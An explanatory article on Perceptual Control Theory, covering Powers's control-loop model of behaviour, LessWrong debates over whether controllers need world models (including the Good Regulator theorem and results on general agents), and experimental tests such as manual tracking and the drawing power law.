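# Perceptual Control Theory as a model of agency in AI alignment debates

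## What Perceptual Control Theory says and how it reached LessWrong

Perceptual Control Theory (PCT) holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to internally set levels. William T. Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, set it out in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers argued that living things work like thermostats and cruise controls, which keep a quantity near a chosen value despite outside influences. From 2009, a few members of LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, took up the theory. It conflicted with the forum's usual model of an agent, in which the agent works out which action will have the best expected results and then takes it.

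The theory is older than the book. In *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers dated its beginnings to 1953 and credited the early cyberneticists Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby with the original inspiration. He and two colleagues, R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland, published a first version in 1960 and expected other researchers to welcome it, but few did. In *Living Control Systems* (1989), Powers complained that he had been writing essentially the same article for almost thirty years.

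### The objection to stimulus and response

Powers wrote against behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains an organism's actions by the stimuli that reach it. In the 1973 book, Powers argued that even psychologists who rejected behaviourism kept its idea of cause and effect. For example, a therapist who would never speak of conditioned reflexes might still say that stress makes a person anxious, which also puts the cause outside the person.

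Powers's standard counterexample to behaviourism is a driver who turns left into Lincoln Street in a crosswind. On the behaviourist account, the street sign is a stimulus and the turn of the wheel is a learned response to it. But the wheel movement that takes the car round the corner on a still day may put it on the kerb on a windy one, and a driver in a closed car can't sense the wind. The same sign would have to produce a different response every day, adjusted by exactly the right amount. Powers also rejected the idea that the brain computes the movements in advance, because the driver can get the same result each day only by acting differently. If someone recorded a driver's muscle tensions on the way home and played them back perfectly the next day, he wrote, the car would end up in a front garden or against a telephone pole.

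In his textbook of PCT research, *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken traces this point to the psychologist William James, who compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Marken takes this as the mark of purpose, because Romeo keeps the same goal and changes his path when something blocks it.

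Powers overstated how completely stimulus-response models dominated psychology. Lindsay (1974), who reviewed the book for *Science*, agreed that the new model differed in kind from stimulus-response models but noted that these were not universal, "Powers notwithstanding". Lindsay added that psychologists had seen the difficulty at least since Edward Thorndike's early experiments, in which cats worked levers and strings to escape from puzzle boxes.

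### One trip round the loop

Powers defined "control" narrowly. One thing controls another if it strongly counteracts whatever would otherwise change the other. Temperature affects the speed of a chemical reaction but does not control it, because when stirring speeds the reaction up, the temperature does not fall to compensate.

A cruise control set to 50 miles per hour shows how a device can meet this definition. It senses the car's speed, the controlled variable, and turns it into an internal signal, *p*. PCT calls this signal the perception, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. The device also holds a reference level, *r*, here 50. It subtracts one from the other to get the error, *r* − *p*, and multiplies the error by a constant, the gain *c*, to get its output:

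*o* = *c*(*r* − *p*)

The output opens or closes the throttle, and the engine changes the speed of the car. Hills and headwinds also change the speed, and PCT groups all such outside influences together as the disturbance, *d*. The output and the disturbance together determine the speed, which becomes the new perception and closes the loop. The output and the perception affect each other simultaneously. Powers thought psychologists had missed this by describing feedback as a chain, in which a response produces a new stimulus, which then produces the next response.

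Because both halves of the loop operate at once, Marken solves their equations together. A simplified version with numbers shows what comes out. Measure the output by the speed it would give the car on a calm, level road, so that *p* = *o* + *d*. Putting the first equation into this one gives

*p* = (*cr* + *d*) / (1 + *c*)

With a gain of 99 and no wind, the car settles at 49.5 miles per hour. Now add a headwind that would by itself take 10 miles per hour off the speed. The car slows to 49.4. The output has risen from 49.5 to 59.4 and so has cancelled 9.9 of the 10 lost, although the cruise control has no wind gauge and only ever used the speed. Marken states the general result as a pair of approximations. When control is good, the perception stays about equal to the reference, and the output mirrors the disturbance. (Engineers usually get rid of the leftover half mile per hour by adding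 a term that accumulates past errors.)

The feedback must have the sign that reduces the error. If a low speed closed the throttle, the error would grow. A designer also cannot raise the gain without limit. In a shower whose temperature lags some seconds behind the tap, a large correction takes effect late and overshoots, which leads to a larger correction the other way. Marken's rule is that the higher the gain, the more slowly the system must respond.

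The loop also explains why behavior can look like a response to a stimulus, the view Powers was arguing against. Someone at the roadside would see the front wheels turn into the wind when a gust hits the car, and the gust would seem to have prompted the steering. But the driver, who never sensed the gust, saw the road begin to shift in the windscreen and steered to bring it back.

### The thermostat and the candle

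Powers claims in the title of his book that organisms control their perceptions, which is a stronger claim than that they control things. Richard Kennaway, who brought the theory to LessWrong, gave readers there an exercise that shows the difference.

A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21. It is 10 degrees outside. Someone puts a lit candle beside the thermostat, keeping it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. If the room was at 20 degrees, the sensor now reads 25, so the heating stays off and the room cools. When the room falls to 15, the sensor reads 20 and the heating comes on. When the room reaches 16, the sensor reads 21 and the heating goes off. The room then stays between 15 and 16 degrees, while the thermostat reads 20 to 21 as before.

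Judged by *p*, the only measure inside the device, control is as good as before, but the people in the room are cold. Here *p* is the room temperature plus 5, so keeping *p* at 20 to 21 keeps the room at 15 to 16. The loop holds *p* steady, and it holds the room temperature steady only as far as *p* follows it. Marken makes the same distinction with an aircraft. A pilot who flies by instruments controls the displayed pitch, roll and yaw, and what the aircraft itself does is a consequence of that.

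Powers placed the reference inside the organism. A driver can see where the car is on the road, but nothing visible through the windscreen marks where it should be. Engineers who studied pilots and gunners after the Second World War instead placed the reference in the task, outside the person, and treated the person as a device that turns visible error into movement. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) listed the focus on such man-machine systems among four blunders that had held back control theory in psychology. He allowed that the mislabelling did little harm when the only aim was to hit the target, but it misled anyone who wanted to know how the gunner works.

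### Controllers that set other controllers

A cruise control has one reference, set by the driver, while a person has a great many that change from moment to moment. Powers explained this by arranging controllers in a hierarchy. In a paper in *Science*, also from 1973, he wrote that a higher system's output is a reference level for a lower system, not a muscle force. Only the lowest level produces movement directly, and the others act by changing which perceptions the levels below them maintain.

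The book describes nine levels. Vaniver (2015) goes through them in order in *Behavior*, a LessWrong post named after the book. The examples below for the first five levels are Vaniver's or close to Vaniver's, and those for the other four come from *Book Review* by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017).

| Level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensity | The tension in one muscle |
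| 2 | Sensation | The combined effort that flexes a wrist; the taste of lemonade |
| 3 | Configuration | The position of the joints in a hand |
| 4 | Transition | A sung note that rises at a steady rate |
| 5 | Sequence | Walking |
| 6 | Relationships | The distance to the car in front |
| 7 | Programs | Driving |
| 8 | Principles | Keeping one's greed low |
| 9 | System concepts | Being a communist |

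Alexander's example of the hierarchy is a driver on an icy road. A system that controls the risk of an accident raises the reference for the distance to the car ahead. The actual distance has not changed, but it is now too short, which creates an error. With Powers's lower levels filled in, the rest might go as follows. The distance error triggers a sequence in which the driver lifts the foot off the accelerator and presses the brake. The sequence sets a reference for how fast the foot should move. That reference sets the target angles of the knee and ankle from moment to moment, and the angles set the combined effort that the leg should feel. The lowest controllers compare the tension in single muscles with their references, and the muscles tighten or slacken. If the leg is tired or the pedal is stiff, the lower loops compensate, and nothing above them has to change.

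A person can feel two of these levels acting at different speeds. In *Controlling your inner control circuits*, Kaj Sotala (2009) passed on a demonstration in which someone holds an arm out straight, having agreed to lower it as soon as a friend pushes down on the hand. When the friend pushes, the arm typically springs back up before going down, because the controller for the arm's position keeps correcting toward the old reference until a slower system changes it.

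In a comment under Vaniver's post, a reader compared this arrangement with Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, a well-known design in robotics. When a subsumption robot meets an obstacle, the avoidance program suspends the walking program and drives the legs itself. In a PCT robot, the avoidance controller only changes the reference for direction, and the walking controllers keep running. The avoidance controller would work equally well on a robot with wheels.

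### How far up the evidence goes

Powers used physiological evidence to support the lower levels of the hierarchy. At the first level, the spinal cord adjusts muscle tension using feedback from sensors in the tendons, an account Alexander considers mainstream. Powers looked for the second level in the sensory nuclei of the brain stem and for the third in the cerebellum and around the thalamus. He also drew on experiments in which stimulating certain neurons made a cat move sometimes one way and sometimes the other. He argued that the current set a reference for position, so the direction of movement depended on where the cat started. If the neurons had commanded a movement, the direction should not have varied.

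Powers also pointed to tremors, since an unstable control loop oscillates. He matched kinds of tremor to levels of the hierarchy. Tremors run at about ten cycles a second when first-level loops fail, and about three in Parkinson's disease, which he assigned to the second level. They are slower still when a patient with cerebellar damage reaches for an object and overshoots. A stack of control loops should show this slowing with each level. But Alexander objects that Parkinsonian tremor usually comes from damage to the basal ganglia and cortex, far from where Powers put the second level.

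Powers said that help from brain experiments "diminishes" from the fourth level up, and that he would rely there on plausible definitions and direct experience. He still thought there was good evidence for placing the fifth level in the inner layer of the cerebral cortex, and he inferred the fourth partly because something had to lie between the third and the fifth. He would not "venture even a guess" about levels above the ninth. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* accordingly gives each of the first five levels its own chapter, 67 pages in all, but covers the remaining four in a single 24-page chapter. Vaniver found little of the earlier chapters' empirical support in that chapter, and believed that later workers had raised the count to about eleven. The count of nine is therefore tentative. Powers proposed that the upper levels have the same architecture as the lower ones, and he based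 this more on an argument from economy than on data.

### Reorganization, and where the top references come from

If every controller gets its reference from the one above it, the top controllers have no source for theirs. This problem is tied to learning, because a newborn has no controllers for driving or honesty, so something has to build them.

Powers calls this process reorganization. The body has variables, more basic than any particular skill, that must stay within bounds, and it inherits the reference levels for them. Vaniver's example is hunger. An ordinary controller reduces its error by changing its output, but when one of these basic variables stays in error, the control systems themselves begin to change, including which signals they combine, what they act on and how strongly. The changes need not be well aimed, because they continue until one removes the error, and that one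 then persists.

Perceptual Control Theory gives reward a different meaning from the behaviourist one. In Alexander's summary, a reward is whatever reduces error in some control system, and a punishment is whatever increases it. For example, rats will work for sugar water but stop after a while, which would be odd if sugar water were simply a reward. If a rat has a reference of, say, 10 millilitres a day, the first 10 millilitres reduce an error and the next millilitre creates a new one.

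Powers wrote in the *Science* paper that the highest reference levels in the hierarchy are inherited and belong with reorganization. Vaniver read the book more loosely and also allowed for early experience and body chemistry, so long as the reference does not come from another neural loop. Inheritance is plausible for hunger, but not for a ninth-level concept like communism. Reorganization has to produce nearly all of such a concept over years, and there is no detailed account of the steps. Powers thought such changes were slow in everyone, and he used this to explain how his own work was received. He wrote in 1989 that to accept control theory, a scientist would have to reorganize a whole view of what an organism is, along with the principles and methods that depended on it.

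### Arrival on LessWrong

The usual model of an intelligent agent on LessWrong was the utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action will lead to it, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 over a certain outcome worth 4, because the total for the first option is 5.

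John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the model a mathematical basis in the 1940s, when they proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules (for instance, it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A) chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The model also separates what an agent wants from what it believes. This made it convenient for discussing minds that nobody had built yet, because people could reason about how a very capable agent would pursue a goal without specifying the goal. The model also suited LessWrong's founding essays, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had presented Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, as the basis of all successful action.

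Kennaway had read Powers in the mid-1990s and came to these essays about a decade later. Both made sense to him, but he could not reconcile them. A thermostat, for example, reliably steers the world towards one outcome, yet it has no probabilities or utilities. He raised the puzzle on LessWrong on 28 April 2009, in a post that introduced control theory and PCT. After reading the replies, he decided that one point needed separate treatment, and in a second post on 4 May he argued that a controller can work without any model of what it controls.

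Sotala's post followed in June. It summarized an article by PJ Eby, a self-help writer who explained procrastination as a conflict between control circuits. The post moved the discussion from thermostats to motivation. Some readers doubted that control theory added anything to Eby's explanations.

Vaniver, who had studied control engineering at graduate level, revived the subject with three posts between 19 and 22 January 2015. Vaniver thought earlier advocates had hurried past the engineering and had not made clear how PCT differed from its competitors. The new series therefore began with a plain introduction to control theory, went on to Powers's hierarchy, and ended with a comparison between controllers and utility maximizers that touched on AI. Alexander published his review on 6 March 2017 on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which many LessWrong members read. He wrote that he had avoided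 the book despite repeated recommendations, until he noticed on the motorway that everything he was doing at the wheel fitted the theory. He found the lower levels of the hierarchy persuasive and the upper ones doubtful.

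## Whether a controller needs a model of the world

Several readers of Kennaway's first post responded that a thermostat must contain a model of the room somewhere. He replied in his second post, *Without models*, calling this assumption a mistake that almost everyone makes when they first encounter control systems.

He argued that a controller can work without a model, knowledge of the disturbances, or predictions. Nothing inside a cruise control represents the slope, the headwind or the way the engine responds to the throttle. It works without predicting that it will work. On a steep enough descent it fails to hold the set speed, but it keeps multiplying the error by the gain exactly as before.

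Kennaway denied only that a controller must contain a model. Many controllers that engineers build do contain one. He used "model" to mean signals inside a system that relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. A cruise control has no such signals. One commenter's example of a controller that does was the Smith predictor, a design for processes in which an action takes effect after a delay. For the slow shower described earlier, it would have one signal for the tap and another for the water temperature that the tap will produce, linked by the same rule as the real tap and water. It could then stop turning the tap before the hot water arrived.

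### The robot on the hill

Kennaway had also written a simulation of a six-legged robot that walks over uneven ground to particles of food. It runs on 44 proportional controllers, which follow the same rule as the cruise control. The robot has no information about the shape of the ground ahead, but people who watched it go round the side of a hill tended to think it had planned the route. It also has no record of how many particles there are or where they lie, but when it went to one particle and not another, they thought it had made a decision. A simulated wind and hand push the robot about, and no variable in its control program represents either force.

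The robot does have a limited model of its own body, as Kennaway accepted. It locates its feet by combining the sensed angles of its joints with the stored lengths of its limb segments, but it stores no value for its mass. The simulation therefore supports his claim about the environment, and it also shows that behaviour that looks planned is weak evidence of planning.

### What the designer has to get right

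The last exercise in the post shows how much knowledge has to go into a controller. The controller is the usual one, *o* = *c*(*r* − *p*). The environment is

d*p*/d*t* = *k*·*o* + *d*

so the output and the disturbance together set how fast the perception changes, and *k* is the strength of the output's effect. Putting the first equation into the second gives

d*p*/d*t* = *ck*(*r* − *p*) + *d*

The perception stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at *p* = *r* + *d*/(*ck*). Any gap between the perception and this resting value shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so a fraction e^(−*ckt*) of it remains after *t* seconds. The gap falls to about 37% of its starting size in 1/(*ck*) seconds, which is called the time constant. If *ck* is 10 per second and a constant disturbance adds 2 units per second, the time constant is 0.1 seconds and the perception settles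 0.2 units above the reference.

The controller's rule contains *c* but not *k*. If the engine loses half its power, *ck* falls to 5, the time constant doubles to 0.2 seconds, and the offset doubles to 0.4 units, but the device still controls. If the designer gives *c* the wrong sign, however, *ck* becomes −10 and the error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. Even with no disturbance, an error of 0.01 units would reach 220 units in one second.

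The designer has to know which way the output pushes the perception, and roughly how hard, to choose the sign and size of the device's gain. The device just has that gain, and no part of it represents what the designer knew.

### The argument over the word "model"

Vladimir Nesov complained that Kennaway had never made clear what a model was, and asked what anyone would expect to observe differently if the claim were true. Nesov wrote that even a rock is a model of the universe under a suitable interpretation. A thermostat seemed to meet Kennaway's definition of a model, because its thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature around it.

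Another reader answered the question about expectations by saying that someone who accepts the claim stops assuming that every mechanism with complex behaviour contains a computer. To defend his definition, Kennaway searched Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong had grown, for the word "model". In the first ten of the 523 hits and a few others, it almost always meant something similar enough in structure to another thing to help predict it. He granted that the bimetallic strip in a thermostat could pass for a one-variable model of the temperature. But a thermometer can contain the same strip without controlling anything. The thermostat controls because of the rule that turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room. This argument was better than the survey of usage because it holds even for readers who use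 "model" more loosely.

Nesov's complaint still applies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as still ambiguous, with uses ranging from learned simulators to generative video models. But all the uses it lists involve generating or predicting what happens in an environment, which a thermostat doesn't do.

SilasBarta, another commenter, proposed a precise definition in which a controller has a model of its environment if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of 16 whole-degree temperatures, so identifying the temperature takes four yes-or-no questions. If the heating is on only for the lower eight, checking the switch leaves three questions, so the switch and the room temperature share one bit of mutual information.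 By this definition, a thermostat has a model. A cruise control even has a model of the wind, because its throttle offsets a headwind almost exactly, and a passenger on a level road could work out the wind from the throttle.

Kennaway replied that this definition described mere entanglement with the world, which nobody on the forum called a model in any other discussion. The definition also explains little about control, since a thermometer shares at least as much information with the room as the thermostat's switch does. The two nearly agreed on the facts, however. SilasBarta accepted that a controller can work without sharing information with all of its environment, and thought Kennaway had been trying to say this.

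Other readers argued that the designer's model was implicit in the device. One compared a thermostat to a person who repeats an earlier decision without rethinking it and still benefits from the earlier thought. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model but said that it stays with the designer. He wrote that "implicit" was here indistinguishable from "not", and that a hammer is not a model of a nail. He argued that once the device is running, its parts explain everything it does. He made the same point about evolution, saying that knowing that a steady body temperature helped mammals to reproduce does not explain how a mammal maintains it.

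In a more useful version of this objection, one reader pointed out that when a machine misbehaves, an engineer can ask which assumptions about the world its design depends on and which of them is false. In the exercise, the sign of *c* is such an assumption. Kennaway could accept this without giving up his claim, because the match between *c* and *k* is a fact about both the controller and its environment, and no signal in the controller carries it.

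The most mathematical objection concerned optimal controllers. In one standard class of problems, where the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the penalty grows with the square of the error, the controller with the lowest average penalty is also linear. A commenter pointed out that a Bayesian reasoner with explicit probabilities for everything could not outperform this controller, and that the controller's internal state could be converted into the reasoner's beliefs, or the beliefs into the state, without losing performance. This equivalence called into question the claim that only the reasoner has a model.

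Kennaway had said in the post that he still needed to digest material on this point, and that "Bayes!" explains nothing without a worked application to the case. The commenter's own caveats help him more. The same linear controller can be optimal for several different problems, so nobody can infer its supposed beliefs about the system without first assuming its purpose and the references it will receive. However, when the sensors are noisy or incomplete, the optimal controller usually includes a filter that runs a copy of the system's equations to estimate what the sensors miss, and that copy is a model in Kennaway's sense. The objection therefore gives some reason to think that the best possible control often needs a model, but it does not show that a cruise control contains one.

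### The Good Regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to refute Kennaway's view that a controller needs no model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, and that a brain which regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment. Powers credited Ashby as an inspiration.

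In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. Regulation is successful when the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, is as low as possible. In any given state, all the best regulator's actions lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could make *Z* more predictable by always producing whichever of those outcomes was already more common overall. The simplest regulator that achieves this minimum entropy always takes the same action in the same state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, which Conant and Ashby call being a model.

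The proof establishes much less than the claim in the title. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents on LessWrong, objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the regulator observes the state directly and never has to infer anything. A regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model of it. Conant and Ashby also conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those needlessly complex.

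Conant and Ashby did discuss devices like the thermostat. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the device can respond only after an error occurs, and some variation always remains. Their example of better regulation is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. This is a fair point about performance, and the offset of 0.2 units in the exercise is an example of it, but it does not show that a thermostat contains a model.

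Kennaway has said repeatedly that he cannot match the good regulator theorem to any control system he knows. In the proof, nothing happens over time, and the regulator does not need to sense the outcome. Low entropy also doesn't specify which outcome is right, so a thermostat that held every room at 40 degrees would count as a perfect regulator. When *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extended the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance, Kennaway asked for a practical example. The post's author replied that it was a toy model, meant for the theory of agents and not for making better thermostats.

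Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator really does have to store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in two instalments, and it has to carry forward what it needs from the first.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The second instalment determines which of many tasks it faces. The tasks are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge call for different actions in at least one of them.

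The regulator's stored information must then correspond exactly to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states of the system. Storing the same thing in two situations with different probabilities would make it do badly at some task, while storing different things in two situations with the same probabilities would waste space. Someone who explores a town in the morning needs to write down only a route if they already know their one errand, but they need a map if they won't learn the errand until the afternoon. A thermostat always has the same task, and it stores at most whether the heating is on.

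Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim about every regulator but changed the meaning of "model". They call a device a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the device and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. For each state of the device, an observer can list the states of the surroundings paired with it in this set and treat that list as the device's belief. They proved that these attributed beliefs always update consistently as sensor readings come in. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes. On their account, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the device, which is close to what Nesov had said about the rock. They also rejected Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers start every design by building a model.

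### Agents with many goals

A stronger theorem from Google DeepMind has a condition similar to Wentworth's about varied tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can reconstruct how a sufficiently capable agent's environment works by observing how the agent responds to different goals.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives goals, which can be chains of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such chains. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable.

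The proof works by offering the agent bets. Take a robot and a door that opens on 30% of attempts. The robot can press button A first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 attempts. Or it can press button B first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is small, a competent robot presses B, and when *k* is large it presses A. It switches near *k* = 30, so its choices reveal the 30%. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

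√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, this comes to about 0.07 on chains of 101 sub-goals and about 0.007 on chains of 10,001. The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average.

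The theorem does not apply to a thermostat because a thermostat cannot take such goals. Its owner can turn the dial, but cannot set it to bring the room to 18 degrees, then 25, then 18 again, or to choose between two such sequences. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only immediate results. Even if the agent is perfect at every goal due on the next step, nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

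The theorem depends on what an agent can do, not on how it works inside, so it could also apply to Powers's hierarchy. If a stack of controllers reliably achieved long and varied goals, its behaviour would reveal a world model. It is less clear whether the stack would have a model in Kennaway's sense. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but they say explicitly that this does not show the agent uses it for planning. They still distinguish their result from the Good Regulator theorem, under which a rule that prescribes the same action in every state could count as a model. The model they recover can at least predict what the environment will do.

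Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The goals in this version still concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. This leaves a gap for PCT, because a PCT controller's goals all concern its own observations, as in the example of the thermostat beside the candle. Cifuentes points out that an agent with such goals could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This is clearest in the extreme case where every state looks the same. Cifuentes left open how much of the world an observer could recover from an agent with goals of this kind.

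### The thermostat and the party

A controller that does not need a model might still work better with one. In a later exchange on LessWrong, Kennaway said he knew of no way in which a thermostat would control better if it contained a model. Another member proposed a deliberately absurd thermostat with a camera and a supercomputer. From past recordings, it learns that when cocktail glasses appear, a crowd will soon heat the room. The room has a heater but no air conditioning, so the thermostat cannot cool it once the guests arrive and instead lets it get a little too cold beforehand.

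Kennaway asked what could be gained by controlling worse now. The answer was a lower total error, if each temperature error is squared before adding. An ordinary thermostat keeps the room exactly right before the party but lets it get 10 degrees too warm during it, for a total of 0² + 10² = 100. If the room starts 2 degrees too cold and ends up 8 degrees too warm, the total is 2² + 8² = 68. On the same assumptions, starting 5 degrees too cold would be better still, at 5² + 5² = 50.

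The camera helps in this example because the thermostat can predict the disturbance but cannot counteract it when it comes. With a powerful enough air conditioner, an ordinary thermostat would keep the error small throughout, and the camera would add little. Kennaway thought the gadget useless anyway, since a thermostat needs only a bimetallic strip and a pair of contacts. He also thought the model would be hard to learn, because a working controller hides how the room would behave without it. The other member replied that the device could occasionally try something else to find out.

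The two agreed that a controller does not have to contain a model. The other member's serious claim was that the brain uses predictive models to regulate and move the body, and that it regulates better with them than without them. Kennaway had written in 2009 that whether the human body contains such models was a matter for experiment.

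## Whether the theory predicts human behaviour

Perceptual Control Theory can predict a person's behaviour only after someone works out which perceptions that person controls. Powers's method for doing so is the Test for the Controlled Variable. *To Mix or Not To Mix*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, describes how the experimenter guesses which variable the person controls, disturbs it, and watches what the person does. The experimenter keeps the guess if the person's actions remove the effect of the disturbance, and makes another if the person lets the variable change.

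An experimenter watching a driver in a crosswind might guess that the driver is controlling the car's position in the lane. Suppose a gust would push an unsteered car a metre to the left, but this car moves only five centimetres. Something has cancelled the other 95 centimetres, and the experimenter can see the wheel turning by about the right amount to do so. The wheel's movement also rules out the guess that the driver is holding it at a fixed angle.

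Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, adds three precautions. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the person to counteract. The experimenter may be measuring something that only usually varies with the controlled variable, as room temperature usually varies with the temperature at the thermostat, but not when a candle stands beside it. Something can also stay constant without being controlled, as when a nail holds an object in place without using energy.

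### Causes that leave no correlation

Psychologists more often measure how strongly a stimulus and a response are correlated. Statistical methods for finding causes in this kind of data usually assume "Faithfulness", which roughly means that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated. Exceptions occur only when separate influences cancel exactly by chance, which should almost never happen. Kennaway argues that control systems break the assumption all the time, because they work by cancelling influences.

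He simulated a simple controller for 1,000 seconds with its reference fixed at 0. Its output changed at a rate proportional to the error, so it accumulated past errors. The perception was the sum of the output and a random disturbance that varied over about a second.

| Variables | Does one directly affect the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
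| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the perception | −0.999 |

In these runs, a correlation smaller than about 0.05 can't be distinguished from zero. As a result, none of the direct effects can be detected from the correlations, and the only strong correlation is between two variables that have no direct connection.

The first zero follows from the controller's rule. With the reference at 0, the rule is d*o*/d*t* = −*kp*, so the perception is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. The average of *o* × *p* over a run of length *T* is then

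(*o*(0)² − *o*(*T*)²) / (2*kT*)

The output stays within bounds, so this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Collecting more data would only make it look more certain that there is no correlation.

The output and the disturbance together determine the perception, so their sum correlates perfectly with it if the disturbance is fully measured. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation fell from 1 to 0.13. The controller had held the perception so steady that the unmeasured part of the disturbance was about seven times larger than the variation in the perception.

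The correlation of −0.999 is misleading in a different way, because it makes the output look like a response to the disturbance, as with the driver's steering in a gust. Powers called this mistake the behavioural illusion, and Marken and Shaffer give the knee jerk as an example. They say the doctor's tap stretches a muscle whose length the spinal cord controls, and the leg kicks as the spinal cord corrects that length.

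The zero correlations depend on the set-up. The cruise control described earlier has an output proportional to its error, so with a fixed reference and exact measurements its output would correlate perfectly with its perception. In Kennaway's example of a controller with that rule, the correlation vanishes because the reference varies too. The simulations also can't show whether people are controllers. But they give psychologists a good reason to disturb variables and see what happens, since psychologists who looked only at correlations could miss a controller entirely.

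### Following a target with a joystick

PCT researchers have mostly tested the theory on tracking tasks. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) used a program and a model that Powers had written. Twenty adults used a joystick to keep a cursor level with a target that moved unpredictably up and down a screen. Each did 45 one-minute runs for the analysis, 30 in one session and 15 at least a week later, and never saw the same target pattern twice.

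The model controls the distance between cursor and target and has four adjustable parameters:

- the reference, which is the distance the person aims for and need not be zero
- the delay before an error has any effect
- the gain
- a damping constant, which makes past output fade

The researchers fitted the model's parameters to each person's first 15 runs, then used the averages, without refitting, to simulate the later runs. The simulated cursor missed the real one by 2.05% of the target's range in the rest of the first session and by 1.82% a week later. Each person's parameters stayed fairly stable, and they differed between people, the gain most of all. Parker and colleagues cite two earlier studies by Bourbon that found correlations of 0.98 between simulated and real movements, one with five people over a year and the other with Bourbon alone over five years.

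These good numbers are weaker evidence for PCT than they seem. Models fitted to other participants did nearly as well, with an error of 1.91% after a week. Even a fake model that kept the cursor exactly on the target would have come close. Its error would have equalled each person's own tracking error, and the researchers had chosen a difficulty that kept this below 3% in preliminary runs. The PCT model may therefore have improved on the fake one by only about a percentage point.

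Most of the model also appears in engineers' models of tracking, which have gains, delays and damping too. Only the internally set reference is specific to PCT, and it contributed least to explaining how accurate the simulations were. When added last, it raised the share of variance explained from 36.5% to 41.3%. The experiment is strong evidence that people track by feedback, but weaker evidence that Powers described the feedback correctly.

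### The speed of a curved movement

A published dispute about drawing gave PCT a harder test. When people draw, they slow down in tight bends. Their speed is often roughly proportional to the cube root of the bend's radius, so they draw a bend with one-eighth the radius at about half the speed. Many researchers think this "power law" reveals something about how the nervous system produces movement.

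In 2017, Marken and Shaffer argued that the law was a behavioural illusion and a by-product of the statistics. For any curved path,

*V* = *R*^(1/3) × *D*^(1/3)

where *D* is a quantity calculated from the velocity and acceleration. Researchers usually leave *D* out when they estimate the exponent of *R*. Marken and Shaffer said that the estimate must then come out near 1/3, give or take a bias that depends on how *D* and *R* vary together.

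Zago and colleagues replied that the equation is an identity, so it holds for every curve, including those that break the law. A car that takes every bend at 30 miles per hour has an exponent of zero, but its *D* rises in the tight bends by enough to keep the equation true. They also pointed out that planets do not follow the law and that people's exponents change with the shape they draw.

In their answer, Marken and Shaffer accepted the point about planets and described a new experiment. A person moved a cursor in an ellipse with a mouse while a computer kept pushing the cursor off course. In a typical trial, the exponent was 0.3 for the cursor's path, close to the usual value, but 0.05 for the mouse's path. They concluded that the law describes the movement the person controls and can't be used to infer anything about the actions that produce it.

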